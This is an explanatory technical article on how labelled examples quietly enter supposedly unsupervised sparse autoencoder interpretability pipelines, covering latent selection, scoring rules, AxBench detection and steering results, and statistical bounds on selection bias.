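# Hidden supervision in unsupervised interpretability: how labels enter through latent selection, tuning and curation

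## What is an unsupervised interpretability pipeline, and where can labels enter it?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Many of its methods begin with labels. A label is a recorded judgement, by a person or a model, of whether an example has some property, such as being in French. Unsupervised methods learn without labels. The best known is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a language model's internal numbers into thousands of simpler parts, without anyone specifying the parts in advance. But to use the parts, researchers often go back to labelled examples, for instance to find the part that corresponds to French. A pipeline has hidden supervision if it uses labels in this way but is described as unsupervised, or compared with other pipelines as if it were.

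### How a sparse autoencoder learns without labels

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for finding which properties of the text these vectors carry. One method is the probe, a simple classifier. To train a probe, a researcher names a property, collects activations with a label for each, and fits a linear map from the activations to the labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be trained without naming a property or labeling the activations.

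It has two halves. Given an activation $x$, the encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

a list much longer than $x$ in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, the basic unit of an SAE. In Gemma Scope 2, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, $\sigma$ keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold that the latent has learned and otherwise sets it to zero, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, explain. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the few latents that are active:

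$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Every latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. The full set of latents is the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0.$$

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The other term counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each. Researchers call the average count per token L0 and use it as their measure of sparsity. (For most of the release McDougall and colleagues replaced the plain count with a penalty that pulls it towards a chosen target.)

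The training target is the activation itself, so the loss doesn't refer to French or any other property of the text. *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?* (2019) therefore classifies autoencoders as internally supervised by the data rather than externally supervised by labels. Because training uses no labels, the entries in the resulting dictionary have no names. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels", and somebody still has to find out what each probe detects.

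### One latent for cooking, stage by stage

Suppose a researcher wants a single latent that is active when a text is about cooking. Published work uses steps similar to those in this invented example.

Labels can first enter through the text used to train the SAE. If a researcher takes a broad sample of web pages, some will contain recipes, but nobody marks which ones, so no label enters. If she worries that recipes are too rare and builds her corpus from pages tagged "food", the loss still uses no labels, but somebody's judgement about each page decided whether it was included. This choice may matter a good deal. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and co-workers on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. SAEs trained on sentences from one grammatical task came close to a dictionary that the team had built from labels, while SAEs trained on general text did worse on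 every test. The general SAEs were also tuned less, so the text may not account for the whole gap.

Training the dictionary follows the formulas above and uses no labels, and checking its reconstructions needs none either. Machine-learning researchers usually set the weights on training data, compare settings on validation data, and report scores on held-out test data. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this division with images. An SAE with 8,192 latents was trained on the training images, and its reconstructions explained 99.8% of the variance in the activations on the test images, a figure calculated without aircraft labels.

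Next the researcher has to choose a dictionary, because she usually has more than one. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen language models, has two dictionaries for each of the 36 layers of one 8-billion-parameter model, one with an L0 of 50 and one with an L0 of 100. That makes 72 dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each, or about 4.7 million candidates for the cooking latent. Gemma Scope 2 also offers a choice of width, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents at four selected layers of each model. Layer, L0 and width are hyperparameters, which are settings that training itself does not determine.

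Researchers can choose settings such as the layer without labels, but they have less information to guide the choice. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2025) attributes this difficulty to the lack of a response variable to compare against, and suggests other criteria, such as how stable the results are. It is quicker to try every layer and keep the one whose best latent most cleanly separates cooking texts from the rest, but this uses labels to choose the layer.

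A common way to find a cooking latent is to assemble a contrast set, say 500 texts about cooking and 500 about other things, run them all through the model and the SAE, and keep the latent whose activity differs most between the two groups. This is latent selection, and here the choice depends entirely on labels. Jørgensen and Hansen did something similar with posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes a cooking forum. Their labels were the tags that users give their own posts. For every post and every latent, they computed the share of tokens on which the latent was active. They counted the latent as predicting a tag whenever that share passed a cut-off, and scored these predictions against the users' tags.

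Labels can also enter through the choice of cut-off. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 19 values, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each pair of latent and tag, and kept the best. A researcher faces a similar choice when steering the model towards cooking by fixing the latent at a high value. To decide how high, she will probably label which of the resulting texts are about cooking, or have another language model label them.

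At some point the latent needs a description in words. McDougall and colleagues showed a language model passages on which a latent was active and passages on which it was not, and asked for an explanation. They then tested whether the model could use the explanation to pick out the active passages from a shuffled list. A description written after the researcher has chosen a latent doesn't affect her choice. But if she finds the latent by searching the descriptions for "cooking", the model's judgement replaces the contrast set as the basis for selection.

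Finally, she measures how well the latent tracks cooking on texts she has not used in any earlier step. She needs labels for this, since there is no other way to know whether the latent is right. Labels used only for measurement are not supervision. They become supervision if she sees a poor score, tries another layer, and measures again on the same texts, because they have then influenced her choice of layer.

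### Hidden supervision, test leakage and prior assumptions

Hidden supervision is the use of labels at any of these stages, except the final measurement, in a pipeline that is described as unsupervised or treated as such in comparisons. One way to find it is to imagine scrambling the labels, so that "cooking" marks a random half of the texts, and running everything again. If the researcher would end up with a different latent, layer or cut-off, her choice depended on the labels.

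Test leakage is a separate fault, in which the examples that produce the reported score have also influenced an earlier choice. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, use "data leakage" more widely, for any spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They found reports of it in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. Their taxonomy includes selecting features on the whole dataset, which applies directly to latent selection. A researcher who does this uses test-set performance to decide which features go into the model. The problem has long been known in biology. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) cites Ambroise and McLachlan, who found severe bias when researchers picked genes using all their samples before estimating the error.

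Hidden supervision and leakage can occur separately. Suppose the researcher picks her cooking latent on 600 labelled texts, chooses the layer and cut-off on another 200, reports accuracy on the last 200, and calls the method unsupervised. She has hidden the supervision, but readers can still expect about the same accuracy on new texts of the same kind. If a colleague says that he selected with labels, but he used all thousand texts to do it, he hides nothing and his reported score will probably still be too high. Jørgensen and Hansen call their pipeline supervised in the abstract. They also held out one of their two layers and four of their eleven forums, including cooking, when tuning their settings, which guards that part of the work against leakage.

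Researchers choose what text to collect and whether to reward sparsity, and they assume that a property of text corresponds to a single direction in the activations. These prior assumptions shape the dictionary, but they differ from label supervision because scrambling the cooking labels would not change them.

### Hard cases

A language model's recorded judgement counts as a label here. If a researcher asks a language model to mark a thousand texts as cooking or not cooking and fits a probe to the answers, few people would call the probe unsupervised just because no human marked the texts. The same reasoning applies to names for SAE latents. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces SAEs as an unsupervised approach, attaches a label written by a language model to every latent, and then uses the result as an "unsupervised data labeler" for new text. The SAE learned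 its dictionary without labels, but the latents' names are judgements about content, and anyone who looks up "cooking" among them relies on those judgements.

Labels are easier to overlook in paired prompts because there is no label column. A researcher writes a few dozen pairs, such as "Explain how to fry an onion" and "Explain how to paint a fence", and looks for latents that activate differently on the two sides. Each prompt's side of the pair is its label. If she shuffled the sides at random, she would find the latent only by luck.

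Published methods vary in how they get such a signal. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe several that aim to make models follow instructions better. One generates contrasting texts that comply with an instruction or violate it, another varies the prompt, and a third uses labelled data on how useful a demonstration is. They ask that all methods being compared have access to the same signals. Varying the prompt need not involve labels. For example, rewording prompts at random and noting which latents stay steady uses none, as long as nobody chose the prompts for their topic.

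Researchers also make some choices on a hunch. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method at layer 32 of a Gemma 2 model. They chose the layer early on because it was in the second half of the network, where they expected steering to work reasonably well. By their account, they did not choose it by comparing labelled scores. Under the scrambling test, such preferences count as prior assumptions. *Subjectivity in Unsupervised Machine Learning Model Selection* (2023), which examines hidden Markov models, an older method for finding patterns in sequences, treats them as the modeller's "degree of freedom".

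A hunch can depend on earlier labels. Our researcher may favour layer 32 because of published results on other concepts, which is an ordinary scientific use of background knowledge. But if she favours it because last month's cooking latent scored best there, she has used last month's labels to choose the layer. Her write-up may look the same in both cases.

### Is anything unsupervised?

*Position* (Lao, 2026), a paper about computer vision, argues that even unlabelled data can carry human supervision. Photographers put the object in the middle of the frame, and people who build datasets keep such pictures. An image search for "cup" returns many cups with the handle on the right. A model trained on these images learns the habits of the people who made and chose them.

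The learning objective can also bring in human choices. In contrastive learning, a model learns to represent two altered copies of an image alike, so whoever picks the alterations decides which differences the model should ignore. Mirroring is harmless for most objects but can reverse the meaning of a road sign. Lao also points to DINO, a family of image models that learn without labels. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, rose when more object-centred images were added to the training data and fell when the added images were more generic. This is good evidence that the method depends on curated data, though it doesn't settle whether curation counts as supervision.

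Lao mainly worries that researchers may credit a new method with something it inherited from the data or from an earlier model. He checked 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from CVPR, a leading vision conference, and found that between 2020 and 2025 a growing share relied on a model already trained elsewhere. An SAE always relies on such a model, because it is built to take one apart. Researchers who study a language model partly want to see this inheritance, because it shows what the model learned from human text. But they can still give the SAE too much credit. Online recipes, for example, follow a set form, with a list of ingredients and numbered steps, so a clean cooking latent may result more from that form than from the merits of the SAE.

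Lao argues that authors should state the assumptions their methods make, and he offers a checklist for doing so. He considers the objection that the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning is largely semantic, because every pipeline involves human choices, from the design of the sensor to the objective, and learning is impossible without assumptions. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) had proved a version of this last point, that without built-in assumptions no unsupervised method can learn representations in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor of the data. Lao agrees that assumptions are unavoidable, but he thinks this is a reason to state them, because readers cannot judge why a method works, or where it will fail, until they know which ones it makes.

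This is a strong argument for disclosure but a weaker one for using the word "supervision". One could agree to disclose everything and still object to calling a photographer's framing "supervision". If the term covers choices like that, no SAE study is unsupervised, and the term no longer distinguishes a researcher who searched 4.7 million latents with labels from one who used no labels. The narrower definition preserves that distinction and treats Lao's examples as prior assumptions, which does not weaken his case for stating them.

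Allerbo and Schön (2025), in *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, show that ordinary supervised methods, from ridge regression to neural networks, can be modified to set every parameter before using the labels and still perform about as well. In their illustration, an algorithm divides a plane into four regions without using any labels. The labels then determine the name of each region but don't change its borders. They conclude that the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning is "less fundamental than it may ...".

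Allerbo and Schön's method closely resembles latent selection, which fixes the dictionary first and brings in labels afterwards. Each of the method's predictions is a weighted sum of the training labels, and only the weights come from unlabelled data, so scrambling the labels would make the predictions worthless. A method can therefore set all its parameters without labels and still depend on them for every prediction.

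Pipelines vary widely in how much information they take from labels. Choosing one latent out of 65,536 can take at most 16 bits from the labels, whereas a probe on the same Qwen model would fit 4,096 weights to them. Even a small amount of label information affects what counts as a fair test. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) warns that tuning an unsupervised method on scores that require ground-truth labels may substantially bias a study, and argues that if labels were available, the method should be compared with semi-supervised and fully supervised methods. The cooking latent should therefore be compared with a probe that has access to the same labelled texts.

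## How are latents chosen from labelled examples, and how much does that gain?

To find her cooking latent, the researcher scores every latent in the dictionary against the labelled texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Most published work uses one of three scoring rules, which can lead to different latents on the same texts.

### Three ways to score a latent

A latent has a value at every token, so she first reduces each text to one number per latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used the value at the last token. Other researchers take the highest value in the text, or an average. Let $z_{ij}$ be the number for latent $j$ on text $i$, $T_1$ the set of cooking texts, and $T_0$ the set of remaining texts.

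The simplest rule compares the average value in the two groups. Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained probes on 113 datasets, kept the latents with the largest

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i \in T_1} z_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_0} z_{ij}\,\right|.$$

Because of the absolute value, a latent can also be chosen for being active on the texts that are not about cooking. The scale of a latent's values also affects the choice, since large values produce large differences. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which compares several kinds of dictionary, corrects for scale by first dividing each latent's values by their average over the examples where it is active.

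Scale makes no difference to the AUROC, which is the chance that a random cooking text has a higher value than a random text from the other group, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}_j = \frac{1}{|T_1|\,|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_1}\sum_{k \in T_0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[z_{ij} > z_{kj}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[z_{ij} = z_{kj}]\Big).$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The F1 score treats the latent as a yes-or-no test, where a value above some cut-off means "cooking":

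$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of cooking texts that the test flags, $FP$ the number of other texts it flags, and $FN$ the number of cooking texts it misses. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) computes F1 for every pair of latent and human-annotated concept, then gives each concept the latent with the highest F1. Plain F1 depends on how common a concept is, so Jørgensen and Hansen multiplied $FP$ by a factor that corrects for each tag's frequency. With their setting, a false positive counts about ten times for a tag that appears on one post in a hundred. They found that this heavier penalty helped a great deal.

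Suppose the dictionary had only four latents and the researcher had only six texts. To compute F1 in this example, the researcher counts any latent value above zero as a yes.

| Latent | Cooking 1 | Cooking 2 | Cooking 3 | Other 1 | Other 2 | Other 3 | Difference in means | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 8 | +4.0 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | +1.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
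| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.7 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Each of the four latents ranks first under some selection rule. D has the largest absolute difference in means, because of a single text unrelated to cooking. If only positive differences count, A ranks first because its values are large, although it is active on every text. B has the highest AUROC and C the highest F1. Changing the details of a rule can also change which latent ranks first. When the absolute difference is divided by the average active value, as in *Beyond SAEs*, C replaces D in first place. If the F1 rule can use other cut-offs, B overtakes C, because a cut-off of 2.5 separates the two groups perfectly.

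The rules also select different latents on real data. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a search for latents that mark clean events in a particle detector. The latent with the largest difference in mean activation was active on many events of all kinds, not only clean ones. A different latent passed the study's AUROC threshold and its controls for confounding properties.

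### Choosing a latent is supervised learning

A supervised learning algorithm takes labelled examples, searches a set of possible predictors, and returns the one that does best on those examples. All three rules do this, with the dictionary's latents as the possible predictors. The scrambling test supports the same conclusion, since swapping the labels of "Cooking 3" and "Other 1" in the table changes the latent with the best AUROC from B to A.

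As with the Qwen dictionaries, the number of latents limits how much information from the labels can enter through the choice of a latent. The limit is 14 bits for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, because fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them ($2^{14} = 16{,}384$), and 17 bits for a dictionary of 131,072.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, study this kind of choice in general. In one example, an analyst measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people, computes how strongly each gene correlates with weight change, and reports the strongest correlation. Russo and Zou quantify how far the choice depends on accidents of the sample by the mutual information between the choice and the computed scores, which they call information usage. When the scores fully determine the choice, as they do here, information usage equals the entropy of the choice.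 This is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is about 11 bits for 2,000 genes.

Information usage reaches the 14-bit limit only when every candidate is equally likely to be chosen. If one latent tracks cooking far better than the others, the researcher will find it with almost any sample of labelled texts, and her information usage will be close to zero. She still needs the labels, because labels for French would lead her to a different latent. The limit covers both what she learns about the concept and what she picks up from chance features of the texts she sampled.

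Searching over more options raises the limit. Trying 19 cut-offs for each latent, as Jørgensen and Hansen did, adds about 4 bits. *Beyond SAEs* also tests classifiers that use the five best latents together. Specifying five latents out of 16,384 can take about 63 bits, not counting the classifier's fitted weights.

The fourteen-bit count limits how much information the choice takes from the labels, not how much the choice improves the score. Measuring that improvement requires testing the same dictionaries with and without labels.

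### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison. The benchmark has two tasks, detecting whether a text expresses a concept and steering a model towards that concept. It covers two layers each of Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2. The SAEs have about 16,000 latents for the smaller model and about 131,000 for the larger one.

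Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of the four layers from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes language models' descriptions of latents. Every concept therefore began as the description of a particular latent, for example "References to rental services and associated equipment".

Each concept had 144 labelled training examples, half of them positive. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positive examples by answering instructions with text that included the concept. The negatives were the Gemma model's answers to other instructions. The test set had about 72 further examples per concept, including hard negatives, in which GPT-4o mini used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

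They used the SAEs in two ways. In the first, they took the latent whose description had supplied the concept, without looking at the training examples. In the second, called SAE-A, they recorded each latent's highest value on each training text, computed the AUROC of those values against the labels, and kept the latent with the highest AUROC.

Several other methods learned from the same 144 examples. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on the negative texts from the average on the positive texts, and uses the result as a direction. A bag-of-words classifier uses the word counts of each text and none of the language model's activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, jointly trains one direction for detection and steering. For prompting, GPT-4o mini either judged whether a text contained the concept, or wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include it. The scores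 below are averages over the four layers.

| Method | What the labelled examples determine | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent named by its description | nothing | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent with the best training AUROC | which latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference-in-means | a direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | a direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | a direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
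| Bag of words | weights on words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Prompting | nothing | 0.929 | 0.894 |

On detection, the named latent's AUROC is 0.247 lower than that of difference-in-means. Choosing the latent with labels recovers 0.222 of this gap, or about 90% (82% to 95% across the four layers). Most of the advantage of difference-in-means therefore came from having labels, and only about a tenth from being free to use directions outside the dictionary. Labels raised the AUROC by 0.25 to 0.29 on the larger model and by 0.16 to 0.19 on the smaller one. The larger model also had larger dictionaries, so either model size or dictionary size could explain the difference.

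Wu and colleagues selected latents on one set of texts and tested them on another, so these gains are not test leakage. The gains also don't depend on having as many positives as negatives. When the team added 3,600 negatives, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, and compared F1 scores instead, the order of the methods hardly changed.

But the 90% depends on a weak starting point. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE performance to the descriptions, which tend to be about individual tokens and miss themes that are more abstract. Better descriptions might raise the 0.695 without any contrast set, and selecting latents with labels would then gain less. The descriptions are also a language model's judgements, so even the 0.695 relies on labels in the broad sense. The comparison favoured the named latent in one respect, because every AxBench concept came from a latent's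 description. A researcher who starts from her own concept may find no description that matches it.

A bag-of-words model, which only counts words, closes 89% of the same gap and beats the latent chosen with labels at two of the four layers. A high AUROC here is therefore weak evidence that the latent represents the concept in any deep sense. Wu and colleagues note that a bag of words exploits statistical regularities in text written by language models. The contrast sets may have made this easier, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones. A latent that responded to GPT-4o mini's style could score well during selection, but it would gain less on the test set, where GPT-4o mini also wrote the hard negatives.

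The dictionary does account for some of the performance. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, ran a similar test on the raw coordinates of the activation instead of latents. The coordinates scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, well below all the SAEs tested. It is less clear how much training the dictionary contributes, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionaries with parts held at random values score almost as well as trained ones.

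### Why the labels did not help steering

Wu and colleagues steered the model by adding the latent's decoder direction to its activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the steering strength from 14 values and another five to compute the score.

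The latents chosen with labels scored 0.157 on steering and the named latents 0.165. Compared concept by concept, the latents chosen with labels won 48.8% of the time, counting ties as half. Wu and colleagues write that "better classification does not directly lead to better steering". This also holds outside SAEs, as the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of latent.

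The labelled texts test only a latent's encoder, but steering uses its decoder direction. A latent could activate on every recipe and nothing else, yet adding its decoder direction might do little to make the model write about food.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two properties separately for 100 random latents in each layer of the same two Gemma models. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that score highest when its decoder direction is projected onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the resulting probability and rank of the highest-ranked token from the list.

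High input scores were typical of latents in early layers, and high output scores were typical of those in late layers. Few latents had both. One latent that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school". Choosing latents by their activity on labelled texts can easily select ones like this.

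Arad and colleagues then returned to the named latents in AxBench and discarded those with low output scores, a step that needs no labelled examples. With their strictest threshold, the average steering score on Gemma-2-9B reached 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140, but their own rerun without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387. The filter therefore accounts for a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, less than the two- to threefold gain they describe over AxBench. The filtered average also excludes every concept whose latent fails the threshold, whereas the AxBench average includes all 500.

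*From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for the concepts that filters drop by measuring the steering score at different shares of concepts kept. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model judged which latents would steer well from evidence about both their inputs and their outputs. Its choices beat the unfiltered set by 23% and the output-score filter by 31%, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. Evidence about outputs can apparently help, but this score may not carry over from the larger model to the smaller one.

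There is also a theoretical reason to expect the mismatch. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that scores computed from how latents behave on texts cannot in general determine what steering will do. Let $F(H)$ be some output of the model, such as the log-probability of an answer, as a function of the activation $H$. If steering adds a fixed vector $\Delta$, its effect for small changes is

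$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Now take a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to every difference between observed activations, and let $x_1$ be one of those activations. Replace $F$ with

$$F_\zeta(H) = F(H) + \zeta^\top (H - x_1).$$

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so all scores based on the texts, including differences in means, stay the same. But the effect of steering changes by $\zeta^\top \Delta$, which can be any number if $\Delta$ points even partly outside the directions in which the observed activations vary. Two models could therefore give the same results on the contrast set and respond to steering in opposite ways.

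Researchers can compute $\nabla F$ directly because they have the model. Guo and colleagues did this for four pairs of models and SAEs, then tested the predictions by switching off single latents. When switching off a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of change correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear fit to the latent's activity. Their groups of test prompts had at most eleven members, so the prompts covered almost none of a typical steering direction. A larger contrast set would reduce this theoretical problem, but the difference between the encoder and the decoder would remain.

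Other evidence on labelled selection for steering is mixed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that taking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to select them. But Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to human tags and steered with them almost as well as with LoRA, a light form of finetuning. Leaving out their output-score filter made little difference. They kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, whereas in AxBench the concept is fixed first and a latent must then be found for it.

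### What "without explicit supervision" covers

Using labels to choose latents makes a large difference to detection, but the usual descriptions of this step are easy to misread. In sparse probing, the standard test, Karvonen and colleagues compare the average activation of every latent on positive and negative examples, keep the best one or few, and train a small probe on them. They write that if these latents match the concept, the probe will be accurate "even though the SAE was not explicitly supervised to isolate that concept". Korznikov and colleagues also describe sparse probing as working "without explicit supervision", and in the same passage they select latents by comparing positive and negative examples.

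Read charitably, both phrases refer only to training the dictionary, and in that sense they are true. Both teams disclose the selection in the same passage. The phrasing also suits SAEBench's purpose, which is to compare dictionaries. Every SAE gets the same labels and the same selection rule, so access to labels can't explain why one scores higher than another. If a single latent matches a concept that nobody had in mind during training, that is a real finding about the dictionary.

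A reader who sees an AUROC of 0.917 credited to an unsupervised method will probably conclude that she could detect her own concept about as well without labelling anything. Without labels, the AUROC in AxBench was 0.695. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes sparse probing with one latent more plainly, as finding the single best latent "that serves as a classifier for a given concept". Wu and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by naming the method that selects latents with labels and reporting its results separately from those of what they call the unsupervised SAE.

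## How good can a latent look because it was the best of thousands?

The best of thousands of latents can score well without closely matching the concept. Its score may come from luck on the labelled texts used for the search, and will then fall on fresh texts. Or the pool may be so large and varied that some direction in it was bound to align partly with the concept, even though training did nothing to put it there. A search with labels can find such a direction, and its score will hold up on fresh texts because the alignment is real. Testing on fresh texts therefore corrects for luck, but can't show whether training the dictionary contributed anything.

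### How high pure noise can score

Take the extreme case of a dictionary in which no latent has anything to do with cooking. Assume that every latent takes continuous values, so that no two texts tie, and that its values are independent of the labels, of the other latents and from one text to the next. Every ordering of the texts is then equally likely, and a latent's AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

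$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of cooking texts and other texts. With 72 of each, as in the AxBench training sets, this is about 0.048, so a single noise latent exceeds 0.6 only about 2% of the time. But the highest of 16,384 independent draws usually lies about four standard deviations above the mean, at 0.69. The table gives the average AUROC of the best noise latent for other sizes, calculated under the same assumptions.

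| Labelled texts | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents | 4.7 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 72 + 72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 500 + 500 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The bottom row has as many texts as the cooking researcher collected, and the last column has as many latents as the 72 Qwen dictionaries together. The number of texts matters much more than the number of latents. Searching almost 300 times as many latents raises the best AUROC on 144 texts from 0.69 to 0.74, while using seven times as many texts lowers it from 0.69 to 0.57. The best noise latent's lead over chance shrinks with the square root of the number of texts but grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of latents.

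With ten texts in each group, noise can look perfect. The ten cooking texts can occupy 184,756 different sets of places in a ranking of all twenty, and only one of these puts them all at the top. The chance that at least one of 131,072 latents produces that ranking is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{184{,}756}\right)^{131{,}072} \approx 0.51.$$

If the researcher also accepts latents that rank all ten texts at the bottom, the chance rises to 0.76. With 72 texts in each group, one group can occupy about $10^{42}$ different sets of ranks, so nobody will find a perfect latent by luck.

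Real latents break these assumptions. Most have a value of zero on most texts, and the ties hold their AUROC near 0.5. A latent that is active on only seven of the 144 texts cannot exceed 0.55, even if all seven are about cooking. To pass 0.69 it would have to be active on at least 28 of the cooking texts. Sparsity therefore lowers the AUROC that luck can produce. (It gives less protection when the researcher selects by difference in means, because one very large value can put a latent first.)

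Latents also overlap, so a dictionary offers fewer independent tries than its size suggests. This lowers the best AUROC that noise can reach, but it has a limited effect, since the best of even 1,000 independent noise latents would have an AUROC of about 0.66. Overlap between texts raises the best AUROC and can matter more. If the 144 texts come from only 20 websites, each with its own style and each entirely about cooking or entirely about something else, the contrast set behaves more like the top row of the table.

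### A guarantee for any dictionary

A standard result in learning theory needs no assumption about how latents relate to one another. Fix a cut-off for each latent in advance, so that it answers yes or no for every text. Hoeffding's inequality states that a single latent's accuracy on $n$ independent texts exceeds its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For $M$ latents, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most $M$ times as large. Setting $M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound that holds for all $M$ latents at once, including the winner:

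$$\text{true accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{measured accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 16,384 latents, 144 texts and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is 0.21. A latent that gets 90% of the labelled texts right is therefore guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to be right on at least 69% of new ones. The allowance rises to 0.23 with 131,072 latents and falls to 0.08 with 16,384 latents and 1,000 texts. Trying 19 cut-offs for each latent in the original case multiplies $M$ by 19 and raises the allowance to 0.23. $\ln M$ is the 14-bit limit on the information selection can take from the labels, expressed in natural logarithms.

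The bound has to cover latents whose accuracy is near 50%, where luck has the most room, and it is too pessimistic about strong ones. If the winning latent makes no mistakes on the 144 texts, a similar argument limits its true error rate to

$$\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{n} \approx 0.088,$$

so it is right on at least 91% of new texts. A researcher whose concept has one clear latent will lose little when she moves to fresh data. She will lose much more if the winner is only slightly ahead of thousands of mediocre candidates.

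Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the cases in between. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small set of test questions, which raises the same statistical problem as keeping the best latent. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation $s$, and each measured score has an independent error with standard deviation $e$. If both are normally distributed, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score on average by

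$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. It is 1.03 for four candidates and about 4 for 16,384. If the latents don't differ at all ($s = 0$), the winner's whole lead is luck, as in the noise calculation. If their true AUROCs spread twice as widely as the error of 0.048, the best latent will measure about 0.93 and have a true AUROC of about 0.84. A latent that is far better than all the others would lose less than the formula implies.

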